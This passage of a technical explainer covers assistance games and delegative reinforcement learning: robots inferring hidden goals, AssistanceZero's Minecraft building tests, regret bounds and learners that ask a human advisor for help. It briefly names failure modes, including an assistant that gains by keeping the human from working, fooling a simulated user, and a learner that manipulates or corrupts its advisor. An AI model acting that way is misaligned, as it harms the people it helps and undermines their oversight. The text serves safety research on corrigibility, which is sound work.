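| One of each | 1.0 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.0 |

By giving up 0.1 at the start, the human gains 0.5 from the robot's work. In general, making two paperclips leads to a total of 92θ, while making one of each leads to 51 for any θ. Making one of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 ≈ 0.446 and 51/92 ≈ 0.554, where the lower bound follows by symmetry.

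The robot has no reason to change its responses once it knows that the human teaches this way. If the human makes one of each, θ is now between 0.446 and 0.554. The average is still 0.5, so the robot's best reply is still to make 50 of each. Neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

Teaching helps most when θ is close to 0.5, where it raises the total from about 46 to 51. Averaged over all values of θ, it raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3. The example proves that acting as if alone can be a mistake, although the average loss in this game is small.

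### Showing a robot around a map

In a larger test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot moving around a grid. Several overlapping patches of reward or penalty covered the grid, and θ was the list of their strengths. The human steered for the first half of the episode. The robot then started from a random square and acted on the reward it had inferred with maximum entropy IRL.

A demonstrator who acted as if alone went straight to the best square and stayed there. The robot learned where that square was but little else, which is a problem for a robot that may start on the other side of the map. A demonstrator who was teaching chose the route τ that maximized

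θ · φ(τ) − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) lists how much of each feature the route contains, and φ_θ is the average list the robot would expect from a person with reward θ. The first term rewards a good route, and the second penalizes a route that would mislead the robot about the reward. η sets the balance between the two terms, and with η = 0 the demonstrator ignores what the robot will infer. In the paper's illustration, the teaching route visited both areas of high reward, and the robot's inferred map was much closer to the true one.

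Across 500 random rewards, teaching led to lower regret than acting alone, with both three and ten features. Teaching also brought the inferred reward closer to the true one on two measures, by a larger margin with three features than with ten.

The researchers also varied β, the rationality that the robot attributed to the demonstrator, and found that regret was lowest at intermediate values. A robot that assumes β = 0 can learn nothing from a demonstration, and one that assumes a very large β can't tell apart the many rewards that share the same best route.

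The demonstrator in these tests was a program that knew exactly how the robot would infer the reward from its demonstrations. People may not know this, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to start teaching once they notice what helps the robot learn. If they do, designers who assume that users are giving ordinary expert demonstrations will misinterpret what their most skilful users do.

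### Learning while acting

Separate learning and acting phases simplify the analysis, but a robot that finishes learning before it starts work wastes time. Suppose a breakfast takes ten minutes to prepare, the first four minutes of work are the same for tea and coffee, and the owner's movements during those four minutes show which drink they want. A robot that watches for four minutes and then starts work finishes after 14 minutes, while one that watches as it works finishes after ten. A robot that learns as it works can also wait to ask a question until the answer would change what it does, and skip questions that turn out not to matter.

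Shah, Freire and colleagues made this case in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) credit them with showing that an assistant of this kind can satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward learning. Merging the phases can't hurt an optimal planner, because the robot can still watch first and act later if that is the best plan.

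The argument depends on the robot having a correct model of the human. Shah and colleagues show that, for a fixed human policy, finding the robot's best response is again a POMDP, with the human as part of the environment. To solve it, the robot needs the probability of each human action in each state under each θ. If these probabilities are wrong, the robot will draw the wrong conclusions from what people do and may plan around help they won't give. The model is especially hard to get right for people who don't yet know what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study this case in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*.

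Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, avoided writing such a model by training both players together. A "principal" program was given which of two kinds of object to collect, and an assistant had to infer this from the principal's behavior. Both players gained 1 point for each correct object and lost 1 for each wrong one. In one version, each move by the principal also subtracted 0.4 points. The principal then moved very little, and the assistant used the direction in which it set off, or the fact that it stayed still, to do nearly all the collecting. Together they scored 3.6, compared with 1.2 for a principal working alone.

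In another version, the players could see only one square around them, and half the time the assistant already knew what to collect. The assistant learned, without being programmed to, that when it didn't know, it could ask by stepping into the principal's view. The principal, also unprogrammed, answered by moving towards the object if it was worth collecting.

The researchers then had ten people play the principal's part, collecting lemons or plums. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone, while two trained programs together scored 4.6. The assistant went for the wrong fruit in 12% of the games with people. The average in the remaining games was 4.7, so misread intentions explained the whole difference between people and the trained programs. The assistant had learned the habits of one partner. In an earlier experiment, trained pairs always opened by moving in the same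 direction, but the direction differed between training runs.

### A house in Minecraft

These games have only a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one based on the video game *Minecraft*, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Human and assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, but only the human can see the plan. Each location can hold one of ten block types, including air. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it takes the building further from it. An assistant that knows very little about the plan can still help with some jobs, such as digging the foundations, but it needs much more precise knowledge to help decorate the house.

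For the first tests, the researchers trained a program to imitate human builders and kept it fixed while the assistant learned. They began with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows how each assistant did with the simulated human on 1,000 new episodes.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
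| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO could easily build a house when it was given the plan. Without the plan, it had to learn both to predict the plan and to act on its predictions, all from a single noisy signal. The shared reward also rose and fell with the human's actions, and acting on even a sensible prediction sometimes lost a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing or breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

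The best version of PPO had no memory, was trained with an extra incentive to place correct blocks, and counted only the points from the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this last change could be dangerous, because an assistant that earns points only for its own work may gain by keeping the human from working.

### Planning with a predicted human

AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero's search requires the result and reward of each move. In the building game, both depend on the hidden plan, which determines what the human does next and which blocks are correct.

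AssistanceZero's network makes four predictions from the history of the game. As in AlphaZero, it predicts which actions are promising and estimates the total reward still to come. It also predicts the human's next action and the block type at each location in the house plan. Predicting each location separately requires only 11,000 probabilities, one for each of ten block types at 1,100 locations, whereas no computer could store a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses.

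To choose an action, the program runs many simulated continuations:

1. At the current history h, it picks the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c π(a | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here Q is the average result of a so far, π is the network's own suggestion, N(h) counts all the simulated choices at h, N(h, a) counts those that chose a, and c is a constant. The second term favours promising actions that the search has rarely tried.
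2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions and works out the next state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted plans.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it hasn't simulated before. There it uses the network's estimate of future reward, and it then updates the averages along the path.

Suppose a location is empty and the network gives an 80% probability that the plan has a wooden block there. Placing a wooden block there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the probability were 30%, the expected reward would be 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the assistant would do better to wait or work elsewhere until the human's actions reveal more.

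The researchers train the network by simulating many games and comparing its predictions with what happened. The simulator has the plan, so the network can learn from the correct answer even though the assistant never sees it during play. The network tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so the researchers also penalized it for moving too far from its earlier predictions. Without this penalty, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25% to 18% in a smaller test, and without memory the assistant contributed nothing.

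The trained network did equally well when it chose actions without searching. Its advantage over PPO therefore comes from searching during training, which taught it which actions to choose, rather than from extra computation during the game.

### Which simulated human to train with

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of the human. They had recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of which included an experienced player as assistant. Two of the models didn't use these recordings and only learned to earn as much reward as possible, one of them with some randomness, like a Boltzmann teacher. Both built far too fast, completing about 96% of the house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. They also predicted people's actions poorly. The one trained with PPO typically assigned a probability of about one in 200,000 to the action a person took.

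Programs that imitated the recordings predicted people much better but worked too slowly because their small errors added up. The best compromise was piKL, which starts from an imitation model and adds a search for reward. The version trained on all the recordings completed 44% of the house in five minutes and typically gave people's actual actions a probability of about 14%.

The two reward-maximizing models assume a nearly rational person, which is convenient in theory, but assistants trained with them did worst when paired with the other simulated humans. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall. These results are direct evidence that an assistance game depends heavily on its model of the human.

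### Tests with other assistants and with people

Laidlaw and colleagues used a piKL model as the human to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained much like today's language models. One learned to predict what a builder would do next without seeing the plan, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The other started from the first model and then learned to imitate the experienced player who had assisted in the recordings. These two assistants reduced the human's work from 245 actions to 240 and 241. AssistanceZero reduced it to 179 and built 26% of the house.

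Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice attempt, they worked alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying orders. They didn't know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

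The comparison did not include full RLHF, which would have required human raters to compare single steps by the assistant. It is hard to say whether moving left is more helpful than moving up. The results therefore show an advantage over imitation, but not over RLHF.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. Each message would be an action, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the task was done. A coding assistant's goal could be to pass hidden tests, so fixing bugs that the user hadn't noticed would raise its score. Fooling the simulated user would not, because the score would depend on the task rather than the user's approval. This protection requires the judge to know the true goal, which is possible in a simulation but not with a real user.

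### Regret when the game repeats

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible teamwork. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove such guarantees for a simpler game that repeats for T rounds. In each round the human has a new preference θ and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not θ, responds, and then sees the reward, a number between 0 and 1. Their measure, assistance regret, compares the two players with the best fixed pair of policies:

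Regret(T) = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward earned)

They achieve sublinear regret for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the best pair earns 0.9 per round, their players will earn at least about 0.57 per round in the long run.

With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, possible pairs of policies. But the assistant's policy is a menu that lists its response to each human action, and the human can pick the best item for the current preference. Adding items to a menu has diminishing returns. If the best item for some preference is worth 0.6, adding one worth 0.9 gains 0.3. If the menu also had an item worth 0.8, the gain would be only 0.1. Functions with this property are called submodular, and there are fast approximate methods for maximizing them.

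The 63% limit comes from a special case. Suppose the human has five buttons and the assistant can cook 100 meals, each satisfying some preferences but not others. The assistant assigns a meal to each button, and the human presses one whose meal they like. The best assignment uses the five meals that together satisfy the most preferences, and finding them is a hard problem called maximum coverage.

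A simple method is to repeatedly add the meal that satisfies the most preferences the menu doesn't yet cover. Each choice closes at least a fifth of the remaining gap to the best menu's total, so after five choices at most 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the original gap is left. With k buttons, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the gap is left. This fraction rises toward 1/e ≈ 37% as k grows, so the method always reaches at least 63% of the best total.

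Computer scientists have long known that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share for maximum coverage unless P = NP. A fast learner with sublinear regret at a higher α would yield such an algorithm if it played the button game repeatedly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no such learner exists unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms could solve a large class of problems that researchers believe are intractable.

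The players must also coordinate. In the proposed method, the human calculates a good pair of policies from past preferences and follows the human's half. The assistant runs a separate standard learning algorithm for each human action. The human changes plan only rarely, which gives the assistant time to adapt. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret over T rounds grows as T^(3/4), so the average regret per round is about 0.1 after 10,000 rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code for communicating a new menu through a series of human actions, regret grows only as √T, and the average after 10,000 rounds falls to about 0.01. No method can improve on √T except by logarithmic factors.

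The guarantee covers changing preferences as long as the assistant's behaviour doesn't influence them. The more serious limitation is that the human has to follow the algorithm too. This is reasonable for two cooperating programs but demanding for a person who wants help with an everyday task.

### Corrigible help after one move

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac look for games that a robot can solve quickly while it works. They also want the robot to be corrigible, which here means that the human can always steer it to the right goal, whatever it believed at the start. (The off-switch game asks the related question of when a robot will let a person turn it off.)

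In one example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the human going first. Structure A needs both new blocks at the side. Structure B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1.

Suppose the human wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 20%. The human puts a block at the side. A robot using IRL reasons that someone building A alone would certainly do this, while someone building B would do it half the time. Its new probability for A is

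0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still considers B more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes B. If the human had started on top, the robot would have been certain of B and completed it as well, so the human has no way to get A. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below 1/3. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because putting the block at the side is perfectly rational for both structures.

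The remedy is to have the robot consider how a human would choose if they were thinking about its response. Suppose the human expects the robot to be somewhat random (β = 1), usually but not always doing what IRL recommends. A human who wants B should start on top, because this leaves the robot in no doubt and earns an expected 1.76 points, compared with 1.32 from the side. A human who wants A should start at the side, where they can expect 0.68 points rather than −0.24. A robot that reasons this way treats a block at the side as a clear sign of A and adds another beside it.

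Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever it assigns every goal its own signals and the human loses no reward by using them. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player, so it is fast enough to run during the task. The proof doesn't cover the paperclip game, because the human had to give up 0.1 in reward to send the right signal.

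The approach relies on people choosing their actions as signals. In the block example, suppose the human wants A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. If the human chooses moves as signals, the new robot completes the right structure every time. If the human acts as if alone, the robot is right every time for A but only half the time for B, because it mistakes a block placed at the side for a signal. That makes it right 60% of the time overall, compared with 80% for the IRL robot. Earlier researchers criticized this kind of inference for the same mistake of seeing signals where none were intended. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least leaves the human in control, since the human always has a move that gets the structure they want, while no move gets A from the IRL robot.

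## Delegating single actions to an advisor

In delegation, the learner acts alone when it considers that safe, and otherwise lets an advisor choose its next action. This is useful when some mistakes are permanent. An assistant that misplaces a block in *Minecraft* can remove it, but suppose a robot is using a coffee machine with two unlabelled buttons, one that makes coffee and one that runs the pump dry and destroys it. The robot can't safely find out by experiment which is which, but the owner can show it by pressing the right button once.

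### Two worlds that look the same

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes the problem with two environments. In both, the learner starts in state s₁ and earns 1 per step while it stays there. In one environment, action a keeps it in s₁ and action b moves it to s₂, where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. In the other, a and b swap roles. s₂ is a trap, which Kosoy defines as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow in proportion to time.

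Suppose the learner's first action is a with probability q. It falls into the trap with probability 1 − q in one environment and q in the other. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so the learner loses about half of the attainable reward on average in at least one environment. Better exploration can't help, because the two environments look identical until the learner acts.

Most theorems about reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assumption. Some assume there are no traps, and others assume the learner returns to its starting state after every episode. Others compare the learner only with what it could have achieved from wherever it ended up. Plaut and colleagues point out that a learner in a trap performs perfectly by that standard, since no action there is better than any other.

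Algorithms designed for such settings eventually enter every trap they encounter. A learner that refuses every untested action isn't much use either, because it never completes tasks such as making coffee.

### When only the advisor knows the reward

Kosoy's earlier essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies a learner that doesn't know the reward or how the world works. At each step, it either takes an action itself or delegates to an advisor. If it delegates, the advisor chooses an action, which has the same effect as if the learner had taken it, and the learner sees which action it was. Only the advisor sees the reward. The setup is an assistance game in which the human, as advisor, acts only on request.

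The learner starts with a list of hypotheses, which may be infinite. Each describes how the world responds to actions, what the reward is and how the advisor behaves. The world can depend on everything that has happened so far, so it need not be an MDP. Kosoy measures success as a weighted average of the rewards rₙ, which lie between 0 and 1:

U = Σ e^(−n/t) rₙ / Σ e^(−n/t), summed over steps n = 0, 1, 2, …

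The horizon t is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter, and it corresponds to a discount factor of γ = e^(−1/t). With t = 10,000, the reward from one step is about 1/10,000 of the total, whereas a trap can make the learner lose nearly all of it.

The advisor can make mistakes, but costly ones must be rare:

P(a) ≤ exp(−β [V − Q(a)]) × P(the advisor's most likely action)

Here V − Q(a) is the loss in U from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. A Boltzmann teacher satisfies this condition, and so does anyone who errs less often. The advisor can often make mistakes that lose little value, but almost never ones that lose a lot. For example, if t = 10,000 and β = 1,000, an action that wastes one step can be at most e^(−0.1), or about 90%, as likely as the best action. A trap that loses half the total value can be at most e^(−500), or about 1 in 10²¹⁷, as likely.

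The main theorem concerns what happens as the horizon grows. If the advisor's rationality satisfies

β(t) / t^(2/3) → ∞

then there is a learner for which, under every hypothesis on the list,

EU*(t) − EU(t) → 0

EU is the learner's expected value of U, and EU* is the highest value that someone who knew the truth could achieve. The learner therefore gets almost all the attainable value over a long enough horizon if the true hypothesis is on its list. A learner that maximizes expected reward under its prior also does this if the prior gives every hypothesis a positive probability.

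The learner's policy must be able to depend on t, because a fixed policy with a 1% chance of entering a trap keeps that chance however long the horizon is. Kosoy's learner becomes more careful as t grows, so its chance of entering a trap shrinks to zero.

In one of Kosoy's examples, the learner has three actions and doesn't know which leads to a trap, which earns 0 and which earns 1. With the numbers above, the advisor may take the good action 52.5% of the time and the useless one 47.5% of the time, so a learner that always delegated would get little more than half the reward. After 1,600 delegations, the good action's share should be about two standard errors above one half. If the learner then takes that action at every step, it will have lost only about 7% of the attainable reward by delegating.

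### Why the exponent is two-thirds

The learner calculates the expected loss from each action by averaging V − Q(a) over its hypotheses. It takes the action with the smallest expected loss if that loss is below a threshold, and otherwise it delegates. The threshold is 1/(β t^(1/x)), where x is a parameter to be chosen. The best x balances the losses from acting alone against those from delegating, as explained in a comment on Kosoy's essay.

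**Acting alone.** The learner acts alone on most of the roughly t steps that matter, and loses at most the threshold on each. The total is about

t × 1/(β t^(1/x)) = t^(1 − 1/x) / β

**Delegating.** A mistake that costs ℓ is at most e^(−βℓ) times as likely as the advisor's favourite action. The product ℓe^(−βℓ) never exceeds 1/(eβ), so the average loss per delegation is of order 1/β. The learner delegates only when its hypotheses disagree so much that every action looks too costly. Kosoy proves that the advisor's choice then provides information of at least order (β × threshold)² = t^(−2/x). With N hypotheses, the learner's initial uncertainty is ln N, so it can delegate only about t^(2/x) times before it runs out of uncertainty. The total loss is about

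t^(2/x) × 1/β = t^(2/x) / β

The exponents are equal when 1 − 1/x = 2/x, which gives x = 3. The table shows both losses, multiplied by β and ignoring constants, for a horizon of a million steps.

| x | Acting alone | Delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 31,623 | 1,000 |

At x = 3 the total loss is of order t^(2/3)/β, which shrinks to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). If actions affect only the immediate reward, a Boltzmann teacher who compares immediate rewards with a fixed rationality meets this condition, because β is then proportional to t.

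The constants are large, however. With three actions and six hypotheses, the proof's upper bound on delegations over t steps is about 323 × t^(2/3), which is below t only when t exceeds 34 million. The learner in the proof also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls to t^(−1/3) or below. Over a million steps, that threshold is 1%, so the learner ignores a 1% chance of ruin.

### Corrupted and mistaken advisors

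The advice may become unreliable if someone tampers with the channel that carries it, the learner manipulates the advisor, or another person takes the advisor's place. Kosoy's theorem still holds if the learner can avoid such corruption for much longer than t steps, with a probability that approaches 1, while earning nearly the maximum reward. Until corruption happens, the advisor must also choose actions as if the learner would respond to it by minimizing the true reward forever.

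This makes corruption the worst possible trap, so the advisor almost never leads the learner into it, and the learner avoids it too. Kosoy considers the condition much too strong, because a learner that already knows a lot could notice the corruption and continue without the advisor. The condition also requires the advisor to foresee the corruption, which is hardest when the learner steers the advisor gradually.

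So far the advisor also had to know how the world works. Kosoy relaxes this by letting the advisor act on beliefs, written ξ, that assign a probability to each possible environment. The learner must consider these beliefs calibrated, so if the advisor gives an environment a probability of 90%, the learner does too. Then, as the horizon grows, the learner's expected value under ξ approaches the best that any policy can achieve under ξ.

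For example, the owner may have lost the coffee machine's manual but be 90% sure that the left button makes coffee. If coffee is worth the risk, the best policy given that belief is to press the left button, despite a 10% chance of destroying the machine. The robot can do the same without violating the guarantee. Kosoy argues that we can't expect much more, because no learner can do well in all possible worlds if an action is ruinous in some and necessary in others, and nothing observable distinguishes them beforehand.

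### An advisor who only has to be sane

In delegative IRL, the learner infers the reward from the advisor's choices, so the advisor's most likely action has to be the best one. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, drops this requirement by letting the learner see the reward. The learner then needs the advisor mainly to show it which actions are safe. An advisor counts as sane if, in every state, they

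- never take an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run, and
- take an optimal action with a probability greater than some number p.

In a world without traps, even an advisor who picks actions at random is sane if p is small enough. A learner that always delegated to such an advisor could do very badly.

The 2019 paper gives a full algorithm for this setting. The world is now an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and the reward for each state is the same under every hypothesis. The N hypotheses differ in how actions change the state and in how the advisor behaves. The learner proceeds as follows:

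1. Give all the hypotheses equal probability.
2. At the start of every interval of m steps, draw one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, and adopt a policy that would be optimal if it were true.
3. At each step, look up the action that this policy recommends. If the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, take it. Otherwise delegate.
4. Update the probabilities using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's choice.
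5. Discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a cutoff η.

If step 5 discards the hypothesis the learner is following, the learner spends the rest of the interval taking any action that passes the test in step 3, and delegates when no action passes.

The test works because a sane advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe. The learner uses its hypotheses about the advisor to apply the test, so it can recognize a safe action in a state where it has never seen the advisor act.

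Suppose the coffee machine has a third button that gives hot water, which is harmless but worthless. The advisor presses it 90% of the time, presses the coffee button 10% of the time, and never presses the one that destroys the pump. The robot knows all this, but not whether the coffee button is the left or the right one. If it draws the hypothesis "left", it wants to press the left button. Under the hypothesis "right", that button destroys the pump and the advisor would never press it, so the robot delegates.

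The robot learns nothing about the other two buttons from seeing hot water. After ten delegations on average, the advisor makes coffee, which rules out the false hypothesis. From then on, the robot makes coffee every time without help, ten times as often as its advisor.

### What a longer horizon buys

For γ close enough to 1, Kosoy proves that

regret < C × [N⁶ ln N (1/p + |A|)(B + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

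Regret is again a share of the total value, |A| is the number of actions, C is an unspecified constant, and B measures how much harm a non-fatal mistake can do. With high probability, the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4).

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 lengthens the horizon from 100 steps to 10,000. The regret bound then falls by a factor of about 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2, and the delegation bound rises by about the same factor. As a share of the horizon, the delegation bound therefore falls by a factor of about 32. Reducing the regret bound by a factor of 10 requires a horizon 10,000 times longer.

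The exponent comes from balancing four sources of loss, given here without constants:

- The learner may discard the true hypothesis, which costs about ηN.
- Switching plans every m steps costs about B/m.
- Following false hypotheses while learning costs about √((1 − γ) m ln N / η).
- Interruptions by the advisor cost about (1 − γ) m ln N (1/p + |A|) / η².

A low cutoff η protects the true hypothesis but makes the learner delegate more often. If η shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and m grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four losses shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4). Over n undiscounted steps, this corresponds to a total regret of order n^(3/4). This bound is weaker than the n^(2/3) for delegative IRL because Kosoy requires much less of the advisor.

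The bound is also weak in absolute terms. With ten hypotheses, three actions, p = 0.1, B = 1 and C assumed to be 1, the horizon must exceed 60 million steps before the bound falls below 1, the most that any learner can lose. Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts would produce about a million hypotheses and make the required horizon more than 10³⁰ times longer. The theorem proves that safe learning is possible in principle, but it gives no useful figure for a real robot.

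### Dangers the advisor cannot remove

A sane advisor is hard to find in a world that is already dangerous. If every step carries a small chance of disaster, every wasted step reduces long-run value, so to be sane the advisor must already be handling the danger as well as possible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was a research associate, mentions a variant without this requirement in its announcement *New paper* (2019). In this variant, the advisor has to be sane only once the danger has passed, and may lose long-run value slowly until then.

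In Kosoy's example, each step carries a 1 in n⁵ risk of disaster until the correct code of n binary digits is submitted. Submitting a wrong code is fatal. The advisor can't work out the code. It types and deletes digits at random, but usually recognizes a wrong code and deletes it. For n = 30, the risk per step is about 1 in 24 million, but a random search takes on the order of a billion steps, so the advisor will almost certainly fail.

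A learner with a short list of candidate codes can type each one and then delegate the decision whether to submit it. If it has ten candidates and the advisor submits a correct code 10% of the time, this takes on the order of a thousand steps. The learner thus succeeds at something its advisor can't do, because the advisor only has to approve a good plan rather than find one.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

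Kosoy's learner needs a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and it must calculate their probabilities exactly. Plaut and colleagues study a learner that needs no such list. It has no prior knowledge of the environment and never sees a reward. There can be infinitely many states, so it may never visit the same state twice. At each step, it can ask a mentor what they would do in the current state, and it sees the answer before it acts.

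The learner's regret is how much less it earns than the mentor would have earned by acting alone from the same starting state. If the learner enters a trap that the mentor would have avoided, its regret includes everything it loses afterwards.

What the learner has in place of prior knowledge is a measure of how similar two states are. Each state s is a point in n-dimensional space, and π_m(s) is the mentor's action there. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

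‖P(s, π_m(s)) − P(s, π_m(s′))‖ ≤ L ‖s − s′‖

P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state after action a in state s. The left side measures how much that distribution changes if the learner, in s, copies what the mentor would do in s′. This change can be at most L times the distance between the two states. For example, the right treatment for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot. If 3 mm is a critical limit, a good encoding has to place the two cases far apart. The learner doesn't need to know L or the encoding, but it must be able to measure the distance from the current state to earlier ones.

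The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class of policies that isn't too complicated. One measure of a class's complexity is its Littlestone dimension d, the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible predictor.

### From predicting the mentor to earning reward

Plaut and colleagues reach their result through three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

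They begin with a learner that predicts the mentor's action at every step and then sees the correct answer. A standard algorithm makes at most d mistakes. The reductions then change the problem as follows:

1. **Fewer answers.** The learner asks at random on about k of the T steps and learns only from those answers. The bound on its expected mistakes rises to dT/k. For d = 5, a million steps and 10,000 questions, it is 500.
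2. **Cheaper mistakes.** The learner follows its prediction only if the mentor has chosen that action in an earlier state within a distance ε. Otherwise it asks, copies the mentor and remembers the answer. A wrong prediction now adds at most Lε to the probability of disaster, so the total added risk is at most LεdT/k.
3. **Reward.** Going wrong at one step can affect the reward at every later step. Regret is therefore at most about T times the total added risk, plus the number of mistakes.

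The problem in the second reduction comes from *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, which considered only safety. In that problem, the total risk has to approach zero. A low average risk per step isn't enough, because a learner that avoids disaster with probability 99.9% at each step has less than a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

The learner can't make ε as small as it likes, because covering an n-dimensional space with balls of radius ε takes about ε^(−n) questions. Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret and the number of questions are then both of order

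T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Both are sublinear. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for worlds with traps and infinitely many states. The learner never uses a reward, so the guarantee holds for every reward function at once. Matching the teacher's features in apprenticeship learning gives a similar guarantee.

With one dimension, the exponent is 3/4, and the bound on the rate of questions after a million steps is about 3%. With ten dimensions, the exponent is 21/22, and the bound after a million steps is about 53%. Halving the ten-dimensional bound would take about four million times as many steps. The learner must also measure distances perfectly, which means always recognizing an unfamiliar situation, and no known method can do that reliably. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that data collected beforehand could greatly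 reduce the number of questions.

Kosoy's learner can do much better than its advisor, but Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that theirs will do nearly as well as the mentor. They write that Kosoy's regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states, but the bound in the 2019 paper depends on the number of hypotheses and doesn't contain the number of states.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a learner that has no mentor but can decline to act when an input looks unfamiliar. The learner starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs, and achieves sublinear regret when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The regret bound also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Declining to act is a good substitute for advice only where doing nothing is safe, as with the coffee machine but not a car on a motorway.

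### Safe in the limit or safe throughout

In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen argues that even a learner that correctly interprets all evidence about what people want isn't safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. If it can learn almost any set of values, some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays could flip exactly the bits of its memory that produce this sequence. The probability is tiny but greater than zero. In the long run, though, such errors make up a small share of what the learner observes, and a competent learner should be able to cope with them.

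Cohen accepted the risk from cosmic rays and asked what theorists should try to prove. Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning is "safe not just asymptotically", because it has a regret bound for finite horizons. Another participant suggested aiming for a PAC guarantee that holds after a given time.

I think both claims are right, because they concern different things.

Kosoy's theorem bounds the expected loss at a finite horizon, but the bound is never zero, so the theorem doesn't contradict Cohen's point about probability 1. It also doesn't cover cosmic rays, since the proof assumes that the learner updates its beliefs correctly. With the constants above, the bound is uninformative unless the horizon is extremely long.

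Cohen also commented on Kosoy's 2017 essay that its result seems to apply only to worlds where the learner can get from any state to any other, which would exclude traps. This appears to be a misreading, because the proof assumes only that the learner can reach every state from the starting state. That allows traps such as a destroyed coffee machine, which the learner can reach but not undo.

### What the advisor has to understand

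A more practical objection is that real advisors don't know their environment well enough to avoid every trap. Kosoy concedes in the 2017 essay that the conditions on the advisor are unrealistic for humans. In the exchange with Cohen, Kosoy argues that most actions that seem reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption that the advisor avoids traps may be approximately true. Kosoy also suggests allowing for an advisor that slowly loses long-run value, and keeping the learner's behaviour statistically close to the advisor's so that the learner also loses value slowly. Staying close to the advisor would make the learner safer but limit how much it could improve on the advisor.

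An advisor who is sane when acting alone may not be sane when taking over from a machine partway through a task. Suppose the robot is halfway through rewiring the coffee machine when it delegates a step to the owner. The owner has made coffee safely for years but would never have started this job and doesn't know which wire is live. One critic made the same point about an AI that delegates a step in building a nuclear reactor to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors.

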